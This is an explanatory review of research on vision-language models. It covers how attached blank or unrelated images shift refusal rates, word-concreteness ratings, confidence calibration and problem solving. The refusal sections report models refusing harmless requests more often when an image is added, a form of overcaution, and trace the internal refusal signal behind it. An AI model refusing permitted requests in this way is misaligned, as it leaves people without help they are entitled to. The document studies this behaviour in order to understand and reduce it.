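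Images that shift a model's refusal threshold by similar amounts can also have different effects on its sensitivity. With reasoning off, MiMo-VL refused 44% of the harmless requests with text alone, 20% with the white image and 22% with the single photograph. It refused 94% of the harmful requests with text alone, 70% with the white image and 88% with the photograph. Sensitivity (d') therefore fell by 0.36 with the white image and rose by 0.21 with the photograph, so the picture's content affected this model even though both pictures made it refuse less often.

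The size of the image mattered less. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 17 settings with smaller, larger and multiple white images, which took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens. Fifteen of these settings showed a clear shift, and none of the images reversed its direction. In 11 of the 12 settings where the image could be made smaller, the smallest version produced at least 77% of the shift caused by the standard image.

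To test whether the longer prompt caused the shift, they replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same number of tokens. The filler had a much smaller effect than the image in nine of the 15 settings and the opposite effect in two. In the other four (Gemma-3-12B, MiMo-VL with reasoning off, and InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on and off), it moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further, so the effect of the image can't be separated from the effect of length.

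Most of the images came after the request, while the filler came before it, so position could also have made a difference. The team therefore tested the filler after the request too. The image still had the larger effect in 10 of the 12 settings where this comparison was possible and the shift was clear.

The strongest evidence that the image itself shifts the threshold therefore comes from 11 of the 17 settings. A long stretch of irrelevant text can evidently change refusals too, since the filler shifted the threshold of Gemma-3-12B by 0.85, more than any white image did in that model.

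### Why some models become stricter

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why a blank image makes some models stricter and others looser. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter and the Thinking version looser, but both versions of Kimi-VL became stricter. InternVL3.5-8B, with the same weights, became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with it on.

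Training data is a more likely explanation. The two LLaVA-1.5 models in the study come from Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. For the Clean version, they removed harmful examples that an automatic classifier had found in LLaVA's training data. For the Mixed version, they added about 3,000 safety examples, all with images. About two thirds of these paired an image with something the model should decline or explain as unsafe.

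On text alone, the Mixed version refused much more than the Clean one, with a threshold 0.90 lower. Adding the white image made the Clean version refuse less readily and the Mixed version more readily, widening the gap between their thresholds to about 2.2. One explanation is that the Mixed version learned to associate images with refusal.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found more evidence for this in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. They trained two other models on the same safety examples, then gave them safe instructions in three forms.

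| Model after safety training | Refused, text alone | Refused, white image | Refused, related image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.6% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.0% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

Both models refused most often when the image was blank. Ding and colleagues blame the training answers, many of which were short refusals beginning with "I'm sorry". When they rewrote the answers to unsafe examples to explain what was unsafe, Qwen2-VL-7B handled 91% of the safe situations correctly instead of 64%. They did not report this comparison for blank white images.

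This helps explain why some models become stricter. Others may become looser if nearly all their training examples with images reward an answer, but nobody has tested that in these models. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on the same requests and varying only how often refusals come with an image.

### Where the image acts inside the model

Zhang and colleagues used four tests to trace the effect. The first looks at settings where the image comes after the request. These language models process text from left to right, so the vector at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The image therefore can't change how the model encodes the request, but the threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings. In those 14, the image must act later, through its own tokens, the marker tokens between the user's turn and the answer, or the answer itself.

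The second test kept the image in the prompt but blocked attention to it, so no information from the image could reach later tokens. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Model and requests | Text alone | White image | Image with attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
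| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

The block removed all or part of the effect in these four models. In a fifth, Kimi-VL, the refusal rate changed in the expected direction, but the test used only 100 requests and the result was inconclusive.

In Qwen3-VL-8B and MiMo-VL, the image came after the request, so blocking attention to the image cut off every route from its content to the answer. The models still refused harmless requests 9 and 10 points more often than with text alone. This remaining increase may come from the block itself or from the image tokens shifting the positions of the later text. In the LLaVA models, the image came before the request, so the test can't show whether the image affected how the model encoded the request or only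 the final decision.

For the third test, the team measured how far the model's internal vector at the last token before the answer lies along a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones. The team calls this the refusal signal. They worked out how the signal relates to refusal on text-only requests, then used that relationship to predict how the image would affect refusal of harmless requests.

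| Model | Actual change in refusals, points | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the signal moved the right way before the answer began, although it predicted twice the actual change in MiMo-VL. In the last two, it hardly moved. The image may affect those two models while they write the answer, or through a part of the internal state that this direction doesn't capture.

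The first three tests don't show whether changing the internal state is enough to cause refusals, so for the fourth, the team measured the average change that the white image makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vector at the last token before the answer, halfway through the network. They added this change to the vector for requests without an image and subtracted it from the vector for requests with one. They adapted the method from an earlier paper. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) had found that harmless and harmful images move a model's internal state in much the same direction.

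With text alone, the model refused 44 of 100 harmless requests. Adding the average change that the white image causes at one token in one layer raised this to 65, while adding a random change of the same size lowered it to 39. With the white image, the model refused 81 requests. Subtracting the average change lowered this to 64, while a random change lowered it only to 79. Adding or subtracting the average change therefore reproduced or removed about half of the image's effect. This is the study's best causal evidence, but it covers only one model and harmless requests.

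### Refusal and the judgment of harm

A model may refuse more often because it judges the requests to be more harmful or because it refuses at a lower level of harm. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the image changes the model's judgment of harm, and d' and c can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. If a model judged every request to be slightly more harmful, c would fall just as it would if the model's threshold for refusing were lower.

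Research on text-only models gives a reason to treat judging harm and refusing as separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared a model's internal vectors at two places in the prompt. At the end of the request, the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Pushing the model along the refusal direction made it refuse harmless requests, but when asked whether such a request could cause harm, it generally still answered no.

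An image placed after the request can't change the vectors at the end of the request. If VLMs, too, store their assessment of harm in those vectors, that assessment stays the same while refusals change. This would suggest that the image changes the model's caution rather than its assessment of harm, but the model could reassess the request at later tokens, especially if it reasons at length. A direct test would be to ask the model whether each request is harmful, with and without the image.

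In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that images cause models to represent requests as safer. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text requests using the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. When the requests came with images, the classifier labeled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. A blank image also moved the vectors toward the safe side.

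However, the classifier used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models encode refusal rather than harmfulness. It may therefore have detected that the model was less likely to refuse, not that it represented the prompt as less harmful. The claim also can't hold for VLMs in general, since models became stricter in ten of the later study's settings.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found the opposite shift in newer models, where both safe and unsafe images moved the internal state toward refusal, most strongly in Gemma 3. Subtracting the average state for plain colored images made safe and unsafe images easier to tell apart. Both this result and the earlier one mostly match the behavior that Zhang and colleagues measured, in which a version of LLaVA-1.5 refused less often and a larger Gemma 3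 refused more often.

### The case that text decides refusal

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) concludes instead that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Li, Zhang and colleagues gave ten VLMs 472 harmful requests and a set of safe ones, each with no image and with seven kinds of image, including a blank one. Zhang and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion and call it incorrect.

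The text of a request affected refusals more than a blank image did. With text alone, the models' refusal rates were 78 to 97 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for safe ones. Adding a blank image changed either rate by at most 10 points.

But Li and colleagues chose requests that made the effect of an image hard to see. They kept a harmful request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, and drew the safe ones from a pool that models answered more than 95% of the time. If an image shifted the threshold by 0.5, a refusal rate of 50% on borderline requests would rise to 69%, but a rate of 97% on obviously harmful requests would rise only to 99%, and a rate of 2% on obviously safe ones only to 6%.

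The table gives thresholds estimated from Li and colleagues' refusal rates, since they didn't calculate any themselves. It covers Gemma-4-31B and the models that appear in both studies.

| Model | Harmful refused, text → blank | Safe refused, text → blank | Shift from the rates of Li and colleagues | Shift in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 6.1 → 15.3 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
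| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 2.0 → 5.3 | +0.36 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 1.1 → 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 2.4 → 3.1 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 98.5 → 98.3 | 2.7 → 3.1 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 3.0 → 3.3 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 → 98.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | +0.47 | – |

The standard errors of the August estimates are roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so only the shifts for Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-31B are clearly larger than the error. The two studies agree closely on the first two, and neither found much of a shift in Qwen3-VL-32B or Qwen3.5-9B. Li and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter with any image, which was easier to see because that model had more room to change on both kinds of request. The shift in Qwen3-VL-8B is more than half as large as the one in Qwen3-VL-2B, but it barely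 shows in the percentages.

Ceiling effects explain less about models that become looser, because a high refusal rate on harmful requests has room to fall. The choice of models matters more for these models. Of the seven settings that became looser in Zhang and colleagues' study, only InternVL3.5-8B was among the ten models that Li and colleagues tested.

The way requests were selected may also have biased the comparison. Requests chosen because models refused them as plain text will include some that the models only narrowly refused. Any small change to the prompt could then lower refusals, even if it doesn't generally make models more likely to comply.

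Li and colleagues' main evidence comes from a search for individual neurons that cause refusals. They tested each candidate by replacing its activity with its average on safe requests. For harmful text, they found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, and disabling them lowered refusals of harmful requests by 43 points on average. For harmful images, they found at most nine, and disabling them had almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests.

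This shows that refusal depends mainly on parts of the model that respond to text, but an image can still affect those parts. Zhang and colleagues also derived their refusal signal from text-only requests, and the white image shifted it in three of their five models. So the neuron results don't conflict with a shift in the threshold.

The studies disagree about photographs. In the August study, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6% of safe requests with text alone, 15% with a blank image and 37% with a random photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, blank images and photographs had almost the same effect on that model. One possible reason is that a random photograph beside an everyday question leads the model to reply that the picture doesn't contain the answer, which a judge may count as a refusal. Reading a sample of those replies would show whether this happened.

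## Rating words with and without pictures

An attached picture can change how a VLM rates a word's concreteness or how easily the word brings an image to mind. Jiang and colleagues found that photographs chosen to match the word mostly raised ratings, which hurt accuracy on abstract words and often helped on concrete ones. Their detailed results show a larger effect from photographs that didn't match the word, which left most models' ratings nearly unrelated to human ones. Much less is known about how multimodal training or an unneeded picture affects a model's confidence in its answers.

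### The words, the pictures and the error measure

Jiang and colleagues used two published sets of norms, which are average ratings from groups of people. One covers the concreteness of 2,082 English words, on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5. The other covers imagery, or how easily a word evokes a mental image, for 2,108 words on a scale from 1 to 7.

They tested five VLMs, all small open models: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), InternVL3 (8 billion), LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion), Pixtral (12 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). Three text-only models, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, rated the same words. Each VLM saw each word in six conditions:

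- no image
- a white image
- random noise
- photographs retrieved for that word from ImageNet, a large labeled collection
- photographs retrieved for that word from Wikimedia Commons
- ImageNet photographs retrieved for a different word

The team asked each question in five wordings and averaged the answers. For example, they asked how tangible the concept was in one wording and whether the senses can perceive it in another.

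Their main measure is root mean square error (RMSE). If rᵢ is the model's rating of word i, hᵢ is the human average and N is the number of words, then:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (rᵢ − hᵢ)² ]

The RMSE is in points on the rating scale. For comparison, a rater who gave every word the average human concreteness rating, 3.29, would have an RMSE of 1.16, which is the standard deviation of the human ratings.

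RMSE combines two kinds of error:

RMSE² = b² + s²

Here b is the average signed error, which is positive if the model rates words too high overall, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. Rating every word too high by the same amount adds to b but not to s. To check the order of the words directly, Jiang and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and people order the words identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

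### What the Qwen pair shows

Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are the only closely matched pair in the study. These are their results for concreteness.

| Model and input | RMSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, text only | 0.745 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no image | 0.984 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, white image | 1.085 | 0.497 |

About 70% of the total increase in error occurs without an image and reflects the difference between the two models, including all the other training that separates them. The rest is interference from the white image. Compared with giving every word a rating of 3.29, the text model cuts the squared error by 59%, the VLM by 28%, and the VLM with a white image by about 13%.

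The white image made Qwen2.5-VL worse at telling which words were more concrete. It barely shifted the ratings overall, which were 0.28 points too low on average without an image and 0.33 too low with one.

The white image lowered Pixtral's error from 1.138 to 0.925. Pixtral rated words 0.59 points too high on average without an image and 0.30 too low with one. Its rank correlation hardly changed (0.659 and 0.655), so the image mostly corrected ratings that had been too high. The same blank image can have opposite effects on different models, as it did with refusals.

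A study of another model family seems to contradict the first step in the Qwen comparison. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) had Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision rate the content words in a set of text questions, with no images. They used a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far each model's distribution of ratings was from the human one. Llama 3.2 Vision had an average divergence of 9.4, slightly closer to the human ratings than Llama 3.1 at 10.1.

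Visual training probably didn't cause this. Meta trained the vision adapter for Llama 3.2 without updating the language model's weights, to keep its text abilities intact. Unless later training changed those weights, the two models should behave alike when there is no image. But the smaller VLM scored 71.9% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, while its text-only counterpart scored 35.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. That gap suggests something went wrong with the prompts or the answer format. The rating prompt also used a scale of 1 to 7, while the human norms run from 1 to 5, and Roy and colleagues don't describe any conversion.

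So the evidence on whether multimodal tuning weakens word ratings comes down to one usable pair of models.

### The wrong photograph

The rank correlations for concreteness show how much the choice of image matters.

| Model | No image | White | Noise | Matched photograph | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.430 | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| InternVL3 | 0.775 | 0.751 | −0.111 | 0.744 | 0.089 |
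| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.039 | 0.040 | −0.085 | 0.004 | −0.025 |
| Pixtral | 0.659 | 0.655 | 0.410 | 0.655 | −0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.600 | 0.497 | 0.564 | 0.629 | 0.206 |

(The matched photographs are from ImageNet.)

LLaVA-1.5's ratings are uninformative here. They averaged about 4.0 with every kind of image and were almost unrelated to the human ratings, so the model was probably answering 4 to nearly everything.

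In the other four models, the wrong photograph worsened the ratings far more than the right one did. Jiang and colleagues included the wrong photograph as a control, to see whether any photograph would have the same effect as a matched one. The models may have been partly rating how well the word fits the picture. If so, a mismatched picture should lower the ratings of concrete words the most, since people rate those words high. Concrete words did drop the most, and with the wrong photograph these four models rated them between 1.2 and 1.8 points too low.

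This result is the more worrying one for anyone using a VLM to judge text, because incidental attachments are usually unrelated to the text. It may not carry over to longer tasks, though. A single word next to a photograph looks a lot like a labeling exercise, and a model may be less likely to compare a page of argument with an unrelated picture.

Noise images could also impair the ratings. InternVL3 ordered the words well with a white image but no better than chance with noise, while Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with noise than with white. A study that used only one of these control images would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the models.

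### Matched photographs push ratings up

On abstract words, a matched photograph raised Qwen2.5-VL's error from 0.765 to 1.069. The model already rated these words 0.60 points too high without an image, and the photograph increased that to about 0.9. It rated concrete words too low, by 1.01 points without an image and 0.61 with an ImageNet photograph. The photograph therefore brought the concrete words closer to human ratings, but it made their order somewhat worse, and the rank correlation fell from 0.628 to 0.520.

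Jiang and colleagues conclude that photographs do the most harm where visual evidence is least relevant. They tested whether people react the same way by asking 50 native English speakers to rate imagery for 500 of the words. Each person rated 100 words, half with a white image and half with an ImageNet photograph, and never saw the same word twice. Each word received five ratings in each condition.

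The next table compares people and models on those 500 words. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the error (s) that remains after removing the average signed error (b), using RMSE² = b² + s².

| | RMSE, white → photograph | Average rise in rating | Remaining error s, white → photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.15 → 1.20 | 0.39 | 1.12 → 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 → 2.03 | 1.15 | 1.34 → 1.26 |
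| InternVL3 | 1.20 → 1.43 | 0.70 | 1.18 → 1.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.93 → 2.26 | 0.51 | 1.46 → 1.42 |
| Pixtral | 1.36 → 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.35 → 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.42 → 1.76 | 1.02 | 1.39 → 1.15 |

People's ratings rose, but their agreement with the norms hardly changed. The models' ratings rose more, and their RMSE grew by 0.23 to 0.65 points.

But the last column fell for people and all five models, so apart from the general rise, the photographs slightly improved the ratings. Rank correlations also rose, from 0.67 to 0.75 for people and by 0.03 to 0.40 for the models, and the increase was statistically clear for people, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. Matched photographs therefore raised the ratings overall, but the models could still tell words apart. The rise matters for a fixed cut-off but hardly at all for a ranking.

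This also casts doubt on the idea that models rely on pictures more when the pictures are least relevant. With a white image, all five models rated low-imagery words too high, and four rated high-imagery words too low. Adding the same amount to every rating would make the first error worse and reduce the second. Each model's ratings rose at least as much for high-imagery words as for low-imagery ones (by 1.32 and 0.71 in Qwen2.5-VL). The extra harm on low-imagery words occurs because their ratings were already too high, not because the models react more strongly to the picture.

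A check of the photographs gives better evidence that models discount irrelevant pictures less than people do. Three team members judged how well one photograph for each word matched the word. They found a clear match for 72% of the high-imagery words but only 21% of the low-imagery ones. For the 75 words with an unrelated or misleading photograph, people's ratings rose by only 0.05, while the models' ratings rose by between 0.30 (InternVL3) and 1.65 (Pixtral). The labels are rough, since all three judges agreed on fewer than half of the word-photograph pairs. A word could also have up to five photographs, so some of the 75 may have had a better match that nobody labeled.

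Two features of the human comparison make the models look worse. People knew from their instructions that the display could be blank or come from an image dataset, but the models got no such explanation. The comparison also starts from a white image, because people didn't rate the words without one. That choice greatly affects the result for Pixtral. Over the full set of words, it rated imagery 1.55 points too high with no image, 0.10 too low with a white image and 1.65 too high with a photograph. The photograph therefore seems to add 1.75 points compared with the white image, but it adds only 0.10 compared with no image. In the other four models, the photograph still adds between 0.4 and 1.1 points compared with no image.

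### Looking inside Qwen2.5-VL

Jiang and colleagues used three methods to study how pictures affect the internal processing of Qwen2.5-VL. The first was probing, in which they trained a simple regression at each layer to predict the human ratings from the model's internal vectors. If the regression predicts the ratings well, the vectors contain the information, whether or not the model uses it. Without an image, the predictions improved over the layers and then leveled off. White and noise images barely changed this pattern, but photographs made the predictions worse, even when the regression used only the vectors of the text tokens.

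These results don't match the model's own ratings well. The white image left the information about concreteness in the vectors, yet the model ranked the words less accurately, so it must have used that information less well. Photographs made imagery harder to predict from the vectors, but the rank correlation of the model's imagery ratings rose from 0.361 to 0.576. One reason for the mismatch may be that the photographs differ from word to word, while the white image is always the same. The photographs therefore add variation to the vectors that is unrelated to the ratings, which makes the ratings harder to predict by regression.

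The second method, canonical correlation analysis, measures how similar two sets of vectors are. It looks for weighted combinations a and b of the features in each set that correlate as strongly as possible across the words:

ρ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Zb)

The team took the final-layer vectors produced with and without an image and reduced each set to its ten main components. They then searched repeatedly for correlated pairs of combinations of these components, one from each set. The correlations stayed high with white or noise images but were much lower with photographs, where the last few were close to zero.

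So photographs changed the vectors in ways that differed from word to word. The high correlations for white images don't rule out an effect, because the team first standardized every feature across the words. If a white image raised or lowered every rating by the same amount, standardizing would remove that change and the correlations could stay the same.

The third method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each token contributed to the model's answer. It gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline (here a black image and padding in place of the user's text) to the real input and adds up how strongly the answer responds to each token along the way. Jiang and colleagues applied it to one word, "nature", which people rated 2.92 for concreteness.

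| Image | Model's rating | Image's share of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.2% |
| Noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 7.8% |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 9.9% |

The pattern fits the idea that the photographs caused the overrating, but it comes from one word and one prompt. The shares also describe support for different answers, "3" in the first two rows and "5" in the last two. The change in rating when only the picture changed is stronger evidence than the attribution.

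### Telling the model to ignore the picture

The simplest remedy the team tried was to add a sentence before the question saying that the image might be irrelevant and asking for a rating based on the word alone. They then tested four other wordings on Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows how much each one reduced the average absolute error with ImageNet photographs, in points on the rating scale. A negative number means the instruction made the ratings worse.

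| Instruction, in short | Abstract words | Concrete words | Low-imagery words | High-imagery words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image may be irrelevant, so rate only the word | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Ignore visual details unrelated to the word | 0.04 | −0.26 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Use the image only if it helps | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Don't let irrelevant content affect the rating | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
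| If word and image don't match, go by the word | 0.35 | −0.38 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

In concreteness ratings, every wording helped on abstract words and hurt on concrete ones, and the losses were usually larger than the gains. In imagery ratings, only two of the five wordings helped on low-imagery words, and one clearly made those ratings worse. The gains were therefore robust to wording for abstract words but not for low-imagery ones, though Jiang and colleagues describe them as robust to wording. The original sentence also helped several of the other VLMs, most consistently on low-imagery words.

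The instruction to ignore the picture may work mainly by lowering the ratings, rather than by making the model ignore the picture. That would improve ratings that the photograph had pushed too high, but worsen ratings of concrete words, which were still too low. Like the similar instruction for irrelevant sound, it is less dependable than leaving the attachment out.

### Does confidence get less reliable?

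Jiang and colleagues didn't measure confidence. The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gets 45 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 24 of 40 right at 60% confidence. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

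Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, measured this for four VLMs and related text-only models on five multiple-choice text tests: MMLU, ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and RACE. They used the probability a model gave its chosen option as its confidence. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Text model → VLM | Average ECE | Tests on which the ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
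| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 0.086 → 0.102 | 2 of 5 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | 0.107 → 0.147 | 4 of 5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat → LLaVA-Llama-2 | 0.129 → 0.101 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.100 → 0.078 | 1 of 5 |

The ECE rose in 7 of the 20 comparisons and fell in 13, and the average barely moved. Many of the individual differences are too small to mean much, because with 500 questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance.

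A model can have a lower ECE because it is less accurate. On RACE, Qwen-7B was right 81% of the time with an average confidence of 69%, so it was underconfident. Qwen-VL-Chat was right 64% of the time with an average confidence of 62%. Its ECE was less than half as large, mainly because it got many more answers wrong, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* reports a much larger effect for one of the same pairs. On a mix of MMLU and ARC questions, ECE was 0.201 for Vicuna-7B and 0.420 for LLaVA-7B. Chen and colleagues found LLaVA-7B more accurate than Vicuna-7B on all five tests, but the later paper found it less accurate, at 39.8% compared with 53.9%.

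That drop in accuracy explains most of the difference in calibration. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, Vicuna's ECE of 0.201 implies an average confidence of about 74%, and LLaVA's ECE of 0.420 implies about 82%. The 8-point rise in confidence would then account for roughly a third of the increase in ECE, and the lost accuracy for the rest. Two other ways of estimating confidence gave smaller increases in ECE, from 0.071 to 0.120 and from 0.092 to 0.162.

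The accuracy loss may be partly a formatting problem. The added module, which supplies imagined image vectors, was trained on only 2,000 questions, with LLaVA's own weights frozen. Accuracy then rose to 62.2%, well above Vicuna's. The module probably helped LLaVA turn knowledge already in its weights into answers, since training on so few questions seems unlikely to have added that much science and history.

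The paper's Qwen comparison shows the same pattern but is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.034, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct had 0.078. The first is a base model, while the second is instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning alone can make a language model overconfident.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction, lowered LLaVA's calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.095. The method divides a model's scores for the answer options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constant was chosen using 500 questions with known answers. Accuracy stayed the same because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the options. An operator who relies on a VLM's confidence could do this with fairly little effort, though the constant may not suit a different kind of question.

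There is even less evidence on attaching an image to a text question. When the same researchers attached pictures that an image generator had made for each question, LLaVA's ECE fell slightly, from 0.420 to 0.395, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Plain white or black images mostly made little difference, but in some settings they worsened both accuracy and calibration. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and there seem to be no published comparisons of current VLMs' calibration on ordinary text questions with and without a blank image.

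Other work on confidence in vision-language models uses images that are relevant to the question. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that the confidence models state in words is generally too high. Most instruction-tuned models and text-reasoning models had an expected calibration error above 0.25 in most settings, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of adding an unneeded picture.

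*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) compares the same model with and without images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 13,077 yes-or-no questions about whether two people in a dialogue shared an understanding, either from the text alone or from the text plus the maps the people were using. The maps may be relevant to the questions, so this isn't a clean test of interference.

| Input | ECE, all questions | ECE where the answer is yes | ECE where the answer is no | Average confidence |
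|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.235 | 86% |
| Text and both maps | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.403 | 91% |

With the maps, the model looked better calibrated overall but became much worse calibrated on questions where the right answer was no. If an attached image makes a model more likely to say yes, and more confident when it does, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because most of the right answers in the test are yes.

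## The same problem given as text, as an image, or as both

Some models solve a problem given as typed text but fail when given a picture of the same text. In the best-studied case, the model could read the picture but answered without working through the problem, and a little training fixed this. Adding a picture can also lower a model's score even when the model has the complete typed text, although the best evidence covers one kind of puzzle and one family of models. If the picture and the text contradict each other, many models follow the text, even when it is wrong and the picture is clear.

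### What each version tests

The two-step run, in which a model solves a problem from its own transcript of the image, splits the loss from using an image into two parts. Let T be the model's accuracy with typed text, R with the transcript and V with the image. Then:

T − V = (T − R) + (R − V)

Here T − R is the loss from misreading, and R − V is the loss from working directly from an image the model can transcribe. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) splits the gap in a similar way. Every model in that study scored lower on MATH-500 problems when they were given as images rather than text.

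Giving the problem as both text and a picture is the most direct test of interference, because the text already contains everything the model needs. The picture also agrees with the text, unlike a blank image or an unrelated photograph, so it can't mislead a model that reads it correctly.

These comparisons depend on the versions containing the same information in a comparable form. *GSM8K-V* (2025) redrew arithmetic word problems as visual scenes. Of 24 models, 20 scored above 90% on the text, but scores fell sharply on the scenes. This drop is weak evidence about how models handle text in images, because a model has to work out which objects and numbers in a scene matter, which a picture of the typed problem doesn't require.

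### How much do models lose with images alone?

The losses vary a lot between models, and even strong models can have large ones. On NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that images lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points in two small Qwen3-VL models, 5.4 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.0 in GPT-5. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports a loss of 1.6 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and 11.7 for GPT-5.2.

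Sun and colleagues tested seven models with five forms of input. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent correct.

| Model | All typed | All in the image | Problem in the image, instructions typed | Transcribe and solve in one response | Transcribe, then solve separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
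| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B did much worse when the whole problem was in the image. Three models scored about the same as with typed text, and the other two, which had scored very low with typed text, did slightly better.

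The low scores with typed text are suspicious. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 19.5% here, but the same model scored 86.0% on GSM8K in the Vision-SR1 study. The prompt told models to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags, and some may have taken this to mean they should write nothing else. Pixtral's score rose from 3.8% to 55.1% when it worked from its own transcript, which should contain nothing that the typed problem lacks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 94.9% to 4.5% when the instructions moved out of the image and into typed text. Differences in reading or arithmetic ability can't easily explain such large changes, so the size of any single gap depends heavily on the prompt.

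Results on real documents were mixed. All five models tested on questions about scientific papers did better with images of the pages than with typed text. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 77.3% with images and 51.9% with text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many such pages in training. However, five of six models did worse with screenshots of Wikipedia than with typed text. That test had only 100 questions, and the wording in the screenshots sometimes differed from the typed passage.

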